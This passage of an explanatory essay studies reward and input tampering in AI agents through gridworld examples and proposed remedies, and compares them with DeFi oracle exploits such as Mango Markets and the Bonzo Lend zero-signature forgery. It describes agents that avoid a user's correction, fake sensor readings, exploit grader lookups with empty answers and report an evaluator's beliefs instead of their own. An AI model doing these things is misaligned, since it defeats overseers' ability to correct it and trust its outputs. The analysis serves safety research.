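Everitt and colleagues examine a remedy for reward function tampering, current-reward-function optimization, which they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on self-rewriting programs. The agent predicts the future states that would follow from a plan and scores all of them with its current reward function. If Θᴿ stands for the reward function, an ordinary agent at time *k* maximizes the sum of *R*(*S*ₜ; Θᴿₜ) over future times *t*, using whichever function is in force at each time. Under current-reward-function optimization, it instead maximizes the sum of *R*(*S*ₜ; Θᴿₖ), so installing a more generous function does not raise a plan's score.

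A second version of the gridworld shows what this achieves. The reward function mistakenly favors rocks at first, and visiting a tile that represents the user corrects it. The agent can also step on tiles that flip the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. An ordinary agent sets both to +1 and collects everything. With current-reward-function optimization, the outcome depends on how the agent plans for its own later behavior:

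- If it takes into account that a corrected reward function would change its later actions, it avoids the user and goes on gathering rocks.
- If it plans as though its present reward function will govern all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user. It accepts the correction and gathers diamonds.

The second result requires the reward function to score only the state of the world and to affect the world only through the agent's actions. The latter condition can fail, for instance, when others can inspect an agent's reward function before deciding whether to cooperate. The agent may then gain by changing the function to impress them.

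Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that keep learning what their users want but whose actions cannot bias what they learn. One kind treats the intended reward function as a hidden fact and users' feedback as evidence about it. Another estimates what users would have taught it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. The remaining incentive is to obtain more informative feedback, which is usually welcome, although an agent might forcefully interrogate a user to get it.

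None of this helps with fake diamonds. The agent's current reward function gives a high score to a predicted view of four diamonds, and the path *A*₁ → Θᴼ → *O* → *R* is still there. A smart contract with unchangeable code has the same problem. No arrow leads from a trader's decision to the contract's rule, so reward function tampering is impossible, but the rule still uses whatever price the feed delivers.

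A recent experiment puts current-reward-function optimization into practice and runs into the same difficulty. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built an agent that examines suspicious new experiences before learning from them. It trains one temporary copy of itself with the new experience and another without it. It then predicts how each copy would behave, scores both predictions with its current estimate of long-term reward, and keeps the experience only if doing so doesn't lower the score. If the estimate is always within ε of the true long-term reward, accepting an experience can make the predicted behavior at most 2ε worse than rejecting it would.

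The agent avoided the cheats in seven environments and performed about as well as agents trained on the intended reward. One environment was a variant of rocks and diamonds with a switch that makes the observed reward for rocks +10. Another, Tomato Watering, involves input tampering because an agent that steps into a bucket sees every tomato as watered. For Tomato Watering, the researchers pretrained the agent in a version with no bucket and gave it a model of the environment without this delusion, which it used to compare the two copies. Its success there therefore depended on accurate information about the tomatoes, which input tampering removes.

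### Removing the path through the reading

If the problem lies in one causal path, the designer can try to give the agent an objective that leaves out whatever its actions achieve through that path. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) does this for paths through what it calls delicate parts of the state, which the agent should have no incentive to influence. In the gridworld, the agent would receive the reward for what it would have seen through a clean lens. For bZx, the equivalent is the loan of 2,733 ETH calculated above.

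*Agent Incentives* gives the example of an online media system that is rewarded for clicks and may gain by changing users' opinions so that they click more. If the system is instead rewarded for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the users' original preferences, changing their opinions earns nothing. But the prediction has to describe users whom the system hasn't already influenced. Any remedy of this kind has the same difficulty, because somebody must work out what the reading would have been without the agent's interference. That was easy for bZx because sUSD traded elsewhere at an undisturbed price, but a robot with a single camera may have no other reading to compare.

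*MONA* (2025) shortens the paths instead. Its agents optimize only the current step's reward plus an approval score, which is meant to account for longer-term consequences. *MONA* uses the path rule to prove that such an agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, while an ordinary agent may have an incentive to control all of them. A MONA agent would not repeatedly visit the special tile just to collect reward for a fake view several steps later, but it could still have an incentive to use a trick that raises its reward in the same step. The bZx attack took a single transaction, so if a transaction counts as one step, shortening the horizon would not have removed the attacker's incentive.

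### Rewarding the history

A reward function that receives only the latest observation cannot distinguish a real diamond from a fake one. If it receives the full history of actions and observations, it can detect that the agent stopped at the special tile on the way. Everitt and colleagues show that if some fixed, non-random policy reliably performs the task, then some reward function based on this history avoids input tampering by giving reward only while the agent follows that policy. In the gridworld, this function rewards an agent that takes one step up, walks to the right and then stops. An agent that makes a detour to collect fake diamonds loses the reward.

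The result proves that a solution exists, but the solution is nearly useless because a designer who can write down the correct sequence of actions doesn't need a learning agent to discover it. A practical reward function would have to recognize success by many routes, including ones the designer never considered, while still rejecting every form of tampering. The condition about a reliable policy is also stronger than it looks, because in an uncertain environment a policy can work reliably only if the observations carry some information about the task.

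### Rewarding beliefs

An agent that has taped a picture of a diamond to its own lens has no reason to believe the diamond is there. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes using this fact. The agent learns a model of its environment from its observations and actions, then computes its utility from the state it infers with that model. A doctored observation has no direct effect on the utility, because the model includes the fact that the agent doctored it.

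Hibbard demonstrates the idea in a tiny environment with three true-or-false variables, *s*, *r* and *v*. At each step, *r* takes the previous value of *s*, and *v* takes the previous value of *r*. The new *s* is true if exactly one of the previous *r* and *v* was true, but there is a 1 percent chance that it takes the opposite value. The agent can see *s* and *v* but not *r*, and gets a utility of 1 whenever it guesses *r* correctly. It can also switch on a delusion box, which lets it choose what it sees in place of *s* and *v*.

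An agent that watches *s* always knows the next *r*. An agent that switches on the box must extrapolate from what it saw earlier, which becomes less reliable as random reversals become more likely. After 69 steps, the chance that no reversal has occurred is about one-half. Fake observations cannot raise the agent's utility, and Hibbard proves that the agent leaves the box switched off.

The proof covers only this example, and Hibbard acknowledges its limits. In a fully predictable environment, an agent that has learned an accurate model no longer needs to observe anything, so its utility function gives it no reason to keep its observations accurate. The designer also has to specify the utility function before the agent has learned its model. In the example, the specification is a description ("the variable that is not observed") that works because it matches exactly one variable in the model,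 but a real specification might match nothing or the wrong thing.

Everitt and colleagues generalized the proposal to a design in which the reward depends on the agent's belief state *B*, a summary of what it has inferred from its history. This makes the predictive model that produces these beliefs a new target for tampering. One model might represent 90 percent confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function built for the first model would encourage the opposite behavior after a switch to the second.

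As before, the agent's incentive to interfere with the predictive model depends on how it plans. If it anticipates how a changed model would affect its later behavior, it may have an incentive to preserve the current model and could therefore resist improvements. It has no incentive to influence future models if it plans as though the current one will remain in use. Both conclusions assume that the reward function stays fixed and that the predictive model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

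Even with those assumptions, belief-based rewards prevent input tampering only under two further conditions. The beliefs must track the task, which requires observations that sometimes reveal how the task is going. The gridworld meets this condition because the agent starts with a clear view and can restore it by trying to add a fifth fake. A model that has to predict what the agent will see after the view clears needs to keep track of the real diamonds. The reward function must also interpret the beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent can seek out belief states that the reward function misreads, and the original problem returns one level further in. (A lending contract cannot even begin here, because it has no access to a borrower's beliefs.)

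One way to make an agent's beliefs readable would be to train it to report them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses causal influence diagrams to show that this cannot be guaranteed to work. In its model, an evaluator rewards the answers it judges most likely to be true. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other conditions. Two agents can then perform perfectly in training: one reports what it believes, and the other reports what the evaluator would believe. A training method with no bias between equally capable agents may produce either. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every optimal agent will report the evaluator's judgments instead of its own beliefs.

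Suppose a designer trains the gridworld agent to report the number of diamonds in the goal area, always with a clean lens. The designer then asks the same question when the goal area is empty but four fake diamonds cover the view. An honest agent answers "none". The other agent answers "four", and nothing in its training record distinguishes it from the honest one. The theorem covers only training methods that depend solely on the agent's behavior, so it leaves open whether beliefs could be read from the agent's internal workings. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its designers divide the world into the same variables, which makes the problem easier than it may be in practice.

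## Mango Markets, October 2022: an accurate feed on a manipulated market

During the bZx attack, sUSD kept trading at its usual rate elsewhere, so there was a sound price to compare with the one bZx read. That comparison was much harder when the trader Avraham Eisenberg attacked the crypto exchange Mango Markets on 11 October 2022, because he bought the MNGO token on all three of the outside exchanges from which Mango took the token's price. The price rose more than tenfold in about 20 minutes, and Mango's feed reported the rise correctly. Eisenberg then borrowed and withdrew about $110 million against the inflated value.

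The details come mainly from two civil complaints by US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (CFTC, 2023) and the Securities and Exchange Commission's *Complaint* (SEC, 2023). Both contain one side's allegations, but Eisenberg publicly acknowledged taking part and disputed only that the trades were illegal.

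### From $0.04 to $0.54

Mango Markets was a set of smart contracts on Solana, a blockchain separate from Ethereum. Its users could borrow against the total value of their accounts and trade perpetual futures, which are bets on an asset's price with no expiry date. The buyer, or long side, gains when the price rises, and the seller, or short side, loses the same amount. Neither has to own the asset. Mango counted a user's paper gains on these contracts as collateral, and calculated those gains using the asset's average price across the three exchanges.

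Eisenberg opened two anonymous accounts and put about $5 million into each. One account then sold the other perpetual futures on 488,302,109 MNGO, nearly as many tokens as the roughly 500 million in circulation. At $0.0382 each, the position was worth about $19 million. Because he held both sides, any gain on the contracts in one account would be matched by an equal loss in the other.

At 6:26 p.m. New York time he began buying the token itself. On one of the three exchanges, where about 120,000 MNGO normally changed hands in an hour, he bought more than 1 million for about $75,000. The SEC lists his orders on what is evidently the same exchange, where his first purchase was at about $0.04. Sixty-seven seconds later he bought 25 tokens at $0.455 each, for about $11 in total. By 6:45 p.m. the three exchanges showed prices of $0.13, $0.45 and $0.91, and the price on Mango peaked at $0.54. He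 bought about 4.5 million tokens in all, so he cannot have spent much more than $4 million, even at the highest price.

With MNGO at $0.54, the long account had a paper gain of $245 million. Eisenberg borrowed against it, making 19 withdrawals that took everything Mango had available to lend. The CFTC values them at $114 million and the SEC at $116 million. MNGO then dropped to about $0.02, below its starting price.

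The table shows the value of the two accounts at each stage, including the $5 million deposits but ignoring the withdrawals. The figures follow from the position size and the starting price.

| Price of MNGO | Long account ($ million) | Short account ($ million) | Both together ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.0382, at the start | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| $0.54, at the peak | 250 | −240 | 10 |
| $0.02, afterwards | −4 | 14 | 10 |

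The combined value of the two accounts is the same at every price, so the only security behind Eisenberg's borrowing was the $10 million he had deposited, apart from an insurance fund that Mango kept for shortfalls. But Mango's contracts treated the accounts as belonging to two different people. He could borrow against the account that had gained and abandon the one that had lost, losing no more than his deposit there.

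Accounts differ on when Eisenberg sold his new tokens. The SEC alleges that he sold only after the price had fallen almost to its old level. The law firm Venable, summarizing the trial evidence in *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case*, says he sold within minutes of the loan and caused the crash himself. The crash put the short account into profit, and he borrowed against that account too.

The bZx attacker used a flash loan and finished in a single transaction, before anyone could react. Eisenberg used his own money, and for 20 minutes anyone who held MNGO could have sold it to him at absurdly high prices. Some people did, since every token he bought had a seller, but so few people traded MNGO that their sales didn't hold the price down. The thin market thus protected him from other traders, as the single transaction had protected the bZx attacker.

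### Manipulated markets and manipulated oracles

In their survey of decentralized finance, Werner and colleagues distinguish two attacks that look alike to the lender. The attacker can change the market price, which the oracle then reports accurately, or corrupt the oracle so that it reports a price the market never had.

Chainlink's *Market Manipulation vs. Oracle Exploits* illustrates the same distinction with an asset that would naturally trade at $100. The failure lies in the market if a manipulator pushes the price to $200 and the feed reports $200, and in the feed if the market stays at $100 and the feed reports $70. Chainlink supplies price feeds, so it has a commercial interest in a distinction that makes others responsible for losses from market manipulation.

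By this standard, Eisenberg manipulated the market rather than the oracle. Nobody forged a price message, as attackers did in some of the incidents of 2026, and the feed averaged its three sources as designed. The CFTC (2023) nonetheless announced its lawsuit as the agency's first case about a scheme "sometimes called 'oracle manipulation.'"

Chainlink's own account makes the boundary less clear, because it also counts poor market coverage as an oracle exploit. Suppose an asset trades on five exchanges, and the feed reads only the three smallest. An attacker who moves prices on those three makes the feed differ from the market-wide price, even though every price it reports is real. The bZx attack fits this description well. Whether the Mango attack does depends on how much MNGO traded outside the three exchanges that Mango's feed read, and at what price. Eisenberg concentrated on those three,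 which suggests that he cared more about the feed's reading than about the market. But the SEC alleges that he also bought on at least one other exchange.

### Input tampering or specification gaming?

The Mango Markets case can look like either a badly written rule or a falsified input. Specification gaming requires accurate readings, so the classification depends on what Mango's price reading was supposed to represent.

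If the feed stood for the price of one MNGO on three exchanges, it was accurate, and Eisenberg gamed the rule Mango used to value his position. He bought from real sellers, and a token has no price apart from what people pay for it. Mango's mistake was to value 488 million tokens at that price, as if someone could sell nearly the whole circulating supply for what the last few tokens had fetched. Eisenberg defended himself in much the same way in a public statement on 15 October, describing the trades as "using the protocol as designed" and blaming the developers' choice of parameters.

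The table supports this view more strongly than his statement does. Even if the rise to $0.54 had been genuine and permanent, most of the $250 million shown in the long account would have been owed by an account that held $5 million. Mango would still have lost about as much if Eisenberg had borrowed the same amount and disappeared.

The argument for input tampering starts from the purpose of the price, which at Mango, as at bZx, was to estimate what the collateral would sell for if the borrower didn't repay. The latest price is a fair guide to that in an undisturbed market, but not when the borrower is doing most of the buying. The SEC estimates that Eisenberg accounted for as much as 90 percent of the day's trading on some exchanges.

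Mango's feed was then like the working camera with a picture of a diamond in front of it. Under the definition based on task-relevant features, this is tampering even though the camera works properly.

Eisenberg's sell orders suggest how far MNGO's price had risen above what a seller could get. At 6:35 p.m. he offered 257,516 tokens at $0.49 each and nobody bought any, which proves little by itself because he was asking slightly more than the market price. At 6:47 p.m., less than two minutes after his last purchase at $0.455, he offered almost 800,000 tokens for at least $0.05 each. Those that sold went for an average of $0.058. A lender trying to sell hundreds of millions of tokens would presumably have gotten far less per token.

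Unlike the picture of a diamond, the price was partly real, because someone with a few thousand MNGO could have sold them for $0.45 while Eisenberg was buying. But it was far too high for a position more than 100 times the size of his purchases. A closer match in the gridworld would be an agent that holds one real diamond so near the lens that the reward function counts it as a hundred.

Causal influence diagrams make the disagreement precise, but they don't determine which variable should be *S*, the state that matters. If *S* is the market price of MNGO, Eisenberg's influence runs along *A* → *S* → *O*, the same path as honest work in the gridworld. If *S* is what the collateral would fetch in a sale, his purchases left *S* almost unchanged, and his influence runs along *A* → Θᴼ → *O*, the same path as the fake diamonds.

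Input tampering is the better description of what Eisenberg did, because a lender's purpose in valuing collateral is clear enough. If the price had stayed at $0.0382, the long account would have been worth its $5 million deposit, and he could not have borrowed anything like $110 million against it. The flawed rule already existed, but he gained nothing from it until he distorted the price reading. Under that rule, a few million dollars of purchases then produced a claim of $245 million.

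The classification matters less for choosing a remedy here than it did for bZx, where only the price reading was at fault. Mango could have fixed either the price reading or its borrowing rules. A price averaged over a day would have smoothed out a 20-minute spike, and a limit on total borrowing against MNGO would have capped the loss regardless of the reported price. Using the median of the three prices instead of their average would have barely helped, because the median had also risen more than tenfold, to $0.45.

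### Settlement, conviction and acquittal

Mango's smart contracts had paid Eisenberg automatically, but on 12 October a majority of Mango's seven-member Upgrade Council voted to halt the platform. The same day, Eisenberg offered to return assets worth about $51 million if Mango would let him keep the rest as a bug bounty, a payment for reporting a software flaw, and agree not to pursue a criminal investigation. After negotiation, holders of MNGO approved a settlement with a similar promise. Two council members cast more than half of the votes in favor. By the CFTC's count, Eisenberg returned about $67 million and kept about $47 million.

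The vote did not bind prosecutors, and federal agents arrested him in Puerto Rico on 26 December 2022. In April 2024 a New York jury found him guilty of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, *Man Convicted For $110 Million Cryptocurrency Scheme*, calls the case the first of open-market cryptocurrency manipulation. The two commodities charges each carried a maximum sentence of 10 years, and the wire fraud charge carried a maximum of 20.

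On 23 May 2025, before sentencing Eisenberg on these charges, Judge Arun Subramanian set aside all three verdicts on two separate grounds. He vacated the two commodities convictions and acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025).

The first was venue. Prosecutors must bring a case in a district where an essential part of the crime took place, and Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico. According to Venable, the government offered two links to New York. A contractor for one of the exchanges had staff in Manhattan who helped identify the manipulation, and a Mango investor in Poughkeepsie had tried unsuccessfully to withdraw MNGO. The judge held that neither was an essential part of the offences. Prosecutors lost on venue even though they only had to show that it was more likely than not to be proper.

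The second ground, which applied only to wire fraud, was that the government had not proved a material misrepresentation. Mango had no terms of service, no rule against manipulation and no stated duty to repay a loan. Prosecutors argued that by pressing a button marked "borrow", Eisenberg had implied that his collateral was valuable. The judge answered that the platform measured the collateral itself, so Eisenberg had not misrepresented anything.

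In a brief of 22 December 2025, prosecutors appealing Eisenberg's acquittal accused the judge of ignoring evidence, according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. They pointed out that Mango's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and to keep a measure of their account's health above zero until they repaid. When DL News described the brief in the first half of 2026, the appeals court had not ruled and Eisenberg was serving a four-year sentence for an unrelated crime. He could also still be retried on the commodities charges, because the judge had vacated those convictions without acquitting him.

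Akin Gump's *A Fractured Framework* lists civil suits filed by the CFTC on 9 January 2023, the SEC on 20 January, and Mango Labs, the company behind the platform, on 25 January. An acquittal for wire fraud does not decide these cases, because civil plaintiffs face a lower standard of proof than prosecutors do.

### Does the ruling mean that code is law?

Some people in decentralized finance hold that "code is law," meaning that users may do whatever a smart contract permits. The Eisenberg ruling is a narrower win for this view than DL News suggests by calling it a rare courtroom victory.

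The commodities convictions failed because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place, which leaves open whether the same trades would support a conviction elsewhere. According to Law360's *3 Rulings Show Hurdles to Proving Market Manipulation Fraud* (2025), the judge treated Mango's functions as potentially relevant to conduct on the platform, since they can define what participants expect of one another. But he judged the purchases of MNGO on other exchanges by their effect on the broader market, rather than by what Mango's code allowed. Eisenberg had distorted the price reading on those exchanges, so this reasoning weakens the idea that Mango's code could authorize the whole scheme.

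The wire fraud ruling gives "code is law" more support, because it allowed Eisenberg to take what the contracts offered without implying a promise to repay. But the ruling relied on the absence of rules, so it may not apply to a platform whose terms require repayment and forbid manipulation. On appeal, the prosecutors argue that Mango's user guide already imposed some of these rules. They also reject the idea that a smart contract is a special kind of counterparty, noting that banks use programs to approve loans too, and that people could change or pause Mango's program, as they did the day after the attack.

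The acquittal also does not show that Mango valued Eisenberg's collateral accurately. Wire fraud, as the court applied it, required a false representation by Eisenberg, but someone can tamper with an input without making any representation. Eisenberg did not have to tell Mango what his collateral was worth, because Mango took the figure from a market in which he was the main buyer.

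## Forged and misconfigured price reports in 2026

The bZx attacker and Eisenberg both had to buy tokens to change a price. In several 2026 incidents, platforms paid out on wildly wrong prices even though nobody had moved a market. The lending platform Bonzo Lend issued about $9 million in loans against tokens worth a few dollars. On the exchange Ostium, bitcoin appeared to rise from $5,000 to $60,000 within one transaction. The platform Moonwell valued a token at $1.12 when it was selling for about $2,200.

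To locate such faults, it helps to divide the route from market to payout into five links:

- the fact, which is what the asset would really sell for
- the source, such as an exchange or a pool, where the feed finds a price
- the message that carries the price to the blockchain, usually with a digital signature
- the verifier, which is contract code that checks whether an approved sender signed the message
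- the formula that turns the price into a payout, including the settings that assign a feed to each asset

The bZx and Mango attackers distorted the source. The faults at Bonzo Lend, Ostium and Moonwell lay further along.

### Bonzo Lend: a signature made of zeros

Bonzo Lend runs on Hedera, a network separate from Ethereum. It took the price of the SAUCE token from a feed built by the company Supra. Anyone could submit a new price to this feed if the message carried a valid signature from Supra's signers.

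On the evening of 10 July, New York time, an attacker deposited 250 SAUCE, worth about $3.50. About 11 minutes later, the attacker submitted a price roughly 12 orders of magnitude too high, according to Bonzo's preliminary incident report, which The Block's *Hedera lending protocol Bonzo Lend hit for $9 million* (2026) summarizes. At that price, the deposit was valued at trillions of dollars. Within seconds the attacker borrowed 6.63 million USDC and 34.5 million wrapped HBAR, a token representing Hedera's own currency, together worth about $9.05 million. The false price remained in place for 45 minutes, during which a second person borrowed about $1 million and then promised to return it.

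The signature on the false price consisted entirely of zeros. Supra's feed used BLS signatures, which work as follows in their textbook form. The signer has a secret number *k* and publishes the key *P* = *kG*, where *G* is a fixed point on a curve. To sign a message *m*, the signer converts it into another point, *H*(*m*), and computes σ = *kH*(*m*). The verifier doesn't know *k*, but it can use a function *e*, called a pairing, to test whether

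*e*(σ, *G*) = *e*(*H*(*m*), *P*).

If the signature is genuine, both sides equal *e*(*H*(*m*), *G*) raised to the power *k*. If σ and *P* are both zero, the two sides are equal for every message, as though the signer's secret number were 0.

The attacker therefore needed the verifier to use a key of zero. Rekt's anonymous article *Bonzo Finance* explains that the attacker's message named a committee of signers outside the range that Supra had filled in, so the lookup returned a key of all zeros instead of an error. Supra has since added three checks, and says the one that rejects zero keys and signatures alone would have stopped the attack.

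Supra's chief executive, Joshua Tobkin, blamed AI-assisted hacking for exposing a flaw that people had missed for two years. Protos' *Supra patched oracle on 11 other chains before $9M Hedera exploit* reports an outside developer's finding that Supra had upgraded the same verifier on 11 other blockchains between 29 June and 3 July. If so, somebody at Supra had probably noticed the problem, and an attacker could have learned where to look from the public upgrades, which may be a simpler explanation than AI-assisted hacking.

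BTC-ECHO's *Dieser DeFi-Hack zeigt ein Millionen-Risiko* reports that Bonzo stressed the attacker had neither used a flash loan nor manipulated the real price of SAUCE. Multiplying a pool's price by 10¹² would take a purchase of almost a million times the pool's reserve, according to the formula from the bZx attack, whereas the cost of forging a message doesn't depend on the number it contains.

In the gridworld's notation, the attacker's action set the reading *O* directly, and the state of the market, *S*, no longer affected it. Nobody was quoting trillions of dollars for 250 SAUCE, whereas in the bZx and Mango attacks, real pools or exchanges had quoted the prices that the contracts read. This attack is therefore a clearer case of input tampering.

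### Ostium: false prices through an approved channel

Ostium offers perpetual futures on assets such as gold, shares and currencies. It runs on Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum. Many of these assets don't trade on a blockchain, so automated services called forwarders deliver a signed price report to Ostium whenever a trade opens or closes. Traders' profits come from a vault of other users' deposits.

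On 15 July an attacker submitted false bitcoin prices to Ostium. Sawinyh (2026), in *The Ostium Exploit*, read the prices from the public record of the largest transaction. The attacker bought bitcoin futures at exactly $5,000, closed the position at about $60,000, and turned a deposit of about 1,000 USDC into 11.86 million. Sawinyh notes that bitcoin was the easiest of Ostium's markets to check against outside prices. An attacker who can write the price report does not need a thinly traded market like the one Eisenberg sought out.

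The attacker had first tried the method with 100 USDC and made about 898 USDC in profit. At that rate of return, staking the whole proceeds again four times turns 1,000 USDC into almost 10 million. This would explain how such a small deposit grew so large, since the main transaction repeated the open-and-close cycle five times. Six further transactions brought the total to $23.75 million. According to Rekt's *Ostium*, the attack took less than five and a half minutes.

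Early coverage, including Protos' *More oracle exploits as Ostium loses over $20M* (2026), suggested that someone had stolen a signing key. Ostium's post-mortem of 29 July, summarized in The Block's *Ostium blames off-chain breach for $24 million exploit* (2026), attributes the attack to unauthorized access to its off-chain infrastructure. The attacker sent the fraudulent reports through forwarder paths that the contracts already recognized. Ostium found no evidence of a flaw in its contract code. Vault depositors bore the loss, while traders' collateral was in separate contracts and was not taken.

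Bonzo's verifier accepted a message it should have rejected. At Ostium, the price was corrupted before it reached the contracts, and the false reports looked valid when they arrived. Both attacks are input tampering, but a better signature check would have stopped only the one on Bonzo.

### Moonwell and Ploutos Money: the wrong settings

Moonwell is a lending platform on Base, another network built on Ethereum. In February 2026, a configuration error made it value cbETH, a token worth about $2,200, at $1.12. The error left Moonwell with $1.78 million of bad debt (loans that nobody will repay and no collateral covers), according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*.

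The low price cost borrowers money too. Suppose someone had borrowed $1,000 against one cbETH. At a reading of $1.12, the loan looked almost entirely unsecured, so a liquidator could repay about $1 of the debt and take a token worth $2,200. The borrower would keep the $1,000 but lose collateral worth more than twice as much, and the lenders would be left with about $999 of unsecured debt. About 181 borrowers suffered net losses totaling $2.68 million between 14 and 18 February, according to the plan described in The Cryptonomist's *Moonwell sets out $2.68M cbETH liquidation compensation framework* (2026). The plan compares the collateral taken with the debt repaid, so its total may overlap with the bad debt.

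Ploutos Money, a smaller lender, made a similar mistake soon afterwards. It assigned Chainlink's bitcoin price feed to the dollar token USDC, so it valued each USDC as one bitcoin. Protos' *DeFi exploiter targets lending protocols with oracle tricks* cites an analysis by the security firm BlockSec, which found that somebody deposited 8 USDC and borrowed 187 ETH. The borrower acted one block after the faulty setting took effect, and the loss was almost $400,000.

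The Ploutos Money incident is a case of specification gaming. The feed reported the price of bitcoin correctly and the borrower did not alter it, but the rule wrongly applied that price to a different asset.

Moonwell's case is harder to classify because one could call $1.12 a false reading, even though Moonwell's own settings produced it. Protos traces the loss to a code change that a Moonwell contributor had written with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6. If the settings count as part of the rule, as they do at Ploutos, the traders who profited were gaming a badly written specification.

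Causal influence diagrams separate these cases from the forgeries without requiring agreement on terms. At Bonzo and Ostium, a path led from the attacker's decision through the price reading to the profit. Moonwell had no such path, because traders could choose which loans to liquidate but could not affect the reported price of $1.12. Cutting every path from users to the feed would therefore have changed nothing at Moonwell, though it would have protected bZx.

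Some failures are neither specification gaming nor tampering. In November 2025, Moonwell lost almost $3.7 million when a Chainlink feed put the price of another token, wrsETH, at about 1.65 million ETH. Somebody exploited the error within 30 seconds, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction*. The reading was false, which rules out specification gaming, but the borrower hadn't falsified it. Similarly, a cleaning agent whose dirt sensor breaks and reports a clean floor may learn to stop cleaning without having touched the sensor.

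Such errors can also do damage when nobody tries to exploit them. On 4 September 2026, a feed run by the company Pragma briefly supplied wrong prices to the lending platform Vesu. Vesu's contracts liquidated 47 loans, affecting about $3 million of collateral, according to Whale Alert's *Vesu says faulty Pragma oracle caused $3 million in abnormal liquidations* (2026).

### The same faults in a reward pipeline

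A reward passes through a similar chain. A log entry takes the place of the price message, and software sometimes checks the entry before the reward function uses it. The reward examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Faulty link | Price feed | Reward pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Source | bZx, Mango: attackers distort the prices that the feed reads | An agent puts a picture of a diamond in front of a working camera |
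| Message | Ostium: false reports arrive through approved forwarders | An agent gets into the service that writes the log and enters false results |
| Verifier | Bonzo Lend: a signature of zeros passes the check | A grader accepts an empty record as proof of success |
| Formula | Moonwell, Ploutos Money: the settings produce or select the wrong price | The reward function reads the wrong variable |

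The fact itself has no row, because changing the fact is what an honest agent is supposed to do.

A fault like Bonzo's can occur in automated grading. Suppose a grader looks up the correct answer under a test number that the agent supplies, then compares it with the agent's answer. If the agent gives the number of a test that doesn't exist, the lookup may return an empty value, which the agent can match by submitting an empty answer and so earn the reward. The comparison works properly, as the pairing equation did, but the grader should have rejected the test number before comparing the answers.

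The mistake at Ploutos Money was like connecting a robot vacuum's reward function to its battery gauge instead of its dirt sensor. The agent would learn to sit on its charger. Both instruments are accurate, so protecting either one from tampering would not get the floor cleaned.

An agent that writes its own reward log can enter the maximum score as easily as any other, just as someone forging a price report can enter any price with the same effort. If the agent instead staged a scene for a camera, it would have to move real objects, and the result could be only as good as the scene.

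### What oracle failures cost in 2026

Crypto projects lost about $972 million in 207 incidents in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the security company Immunefi that The Block cites. Protos counts over $900 million lost in 87 incidents in decentralized finance alone. Stolen private keys and attacks on bridges, which carry assets between blockchains, caused more than 80 percent of those losses, so price oracle failures of all kinds must account for less than 20 percent.

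Losses were larger in July, when Bonzo Lend and Ostium lost a combined $32.8 million in less than a week. Rekt's *Nostra* (2026) reports that in September an attacker rigged a thinly traded pool and borrowed about $3.5 million from the lender Nostra. With Moonwell's bad debt and the loss at Ploutos Money, the five incidents total about $38 million, and Ostium accounts for more than 60 percent of it.

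Any such total depends on how people classify the incidents. Protos calls Summer.fi's loss of about $6 million in July a price manipulation attack, while BlockSec's *~$36M Lost* (2026) lists it as a misconfiguration. The Ostium incident could equally count as an infrastructure breach. Liquidation totals can also overstate losses. In March a timestamp error in a price feed set off $27 million of mistaken liquidations on Aave, but the borrowers' net loss was smaller because the liquidations also reduced their debts.

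### Securing one link at a time

A verifier with all of Supra's new checks would accept a false report from a trusted sender. Stronger protection for Supra's signing keys would not have prevented the attack on Bonzo, because the attacker didn't need a key. The two measures together would not have protected Ploutos Money, because the price it received was real and came from the legitimate sender.

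Narula (2026) argues that integrity likewise depended on the whole system in a theft from Liquid, a network linked to Bitcoin. A service called SideSwap passed on almost all of Liquid's bitcoin to the thieves, apparently checking only that the transfers were valid and properly signed. Narula thinks formally verifying the cryptography would not have prevented the theft, because the bug was in the code around it.

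Dividing up security reviews can leave the same gaps. Bonzo's bug bounty covered its own contracts but excluded third-party contracts, including Supra's verifier. Ostium told researchers in its program to assume the forwarders were trustworthy. The security firm Zellic excluded key custody and infrastructure from its 2024 review of Ostium's contracts. Rekt reports that Zellic warned in November 2025 that a compromised forwarder could cause more problems than its report listed. Ostium fixed the example Zellic had given, and the attack came eight months later.

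A check on the final price, just before the formula uses it, can catch faults from several links. The price was off by a factor of about 12 at Ostium, about 2,000 at Moonwell and far more at Bonzo, so even a crude comparison with an independent price would have exposed all three errors. QuillAudits recommends this kind of cross-check for every asset a lender accepts as collateral. Bonzo had a second feed for some assets but not for SAUCE. The second price must also be able to block the first, whereas Nostra's feed blended a sound quote with the rigged one.

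Such a check limits the size of a false price but can't show that a price within the limit is true. Suppose an exchange rejects any price more than 2 percent away from the last one, and an attacker who controls the reports can open positions worth 50 times their stake. A false rise of 2 percent then doubles the attacker's money. Ignoring fees and limits on position size, 15 such trades turn 1,000 USDC into more than 32 million.

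## REALab: agents that move the blocks storing their reward

The people who forged price reports in 2026 changed a number after it left the market and before a contract used it. An agent could do the same to its reward if it could reach the place where the reward is stored. In 2020 the AI laboratory DeepMind built a simulator called REALab to study agents that can reach it.

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a platform in which an agent sees a three-dimensional world in the first person and moves around it collecting apples. The platform stores the agent's reward as the distance between two blocks in the same world, and the agent can push, carry or throw the blocks. An ordinary simulator would instead send the reward for each apple straight to the learning algorithm, through a channel that the agent cannot touch.

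### A number stored in two blocks

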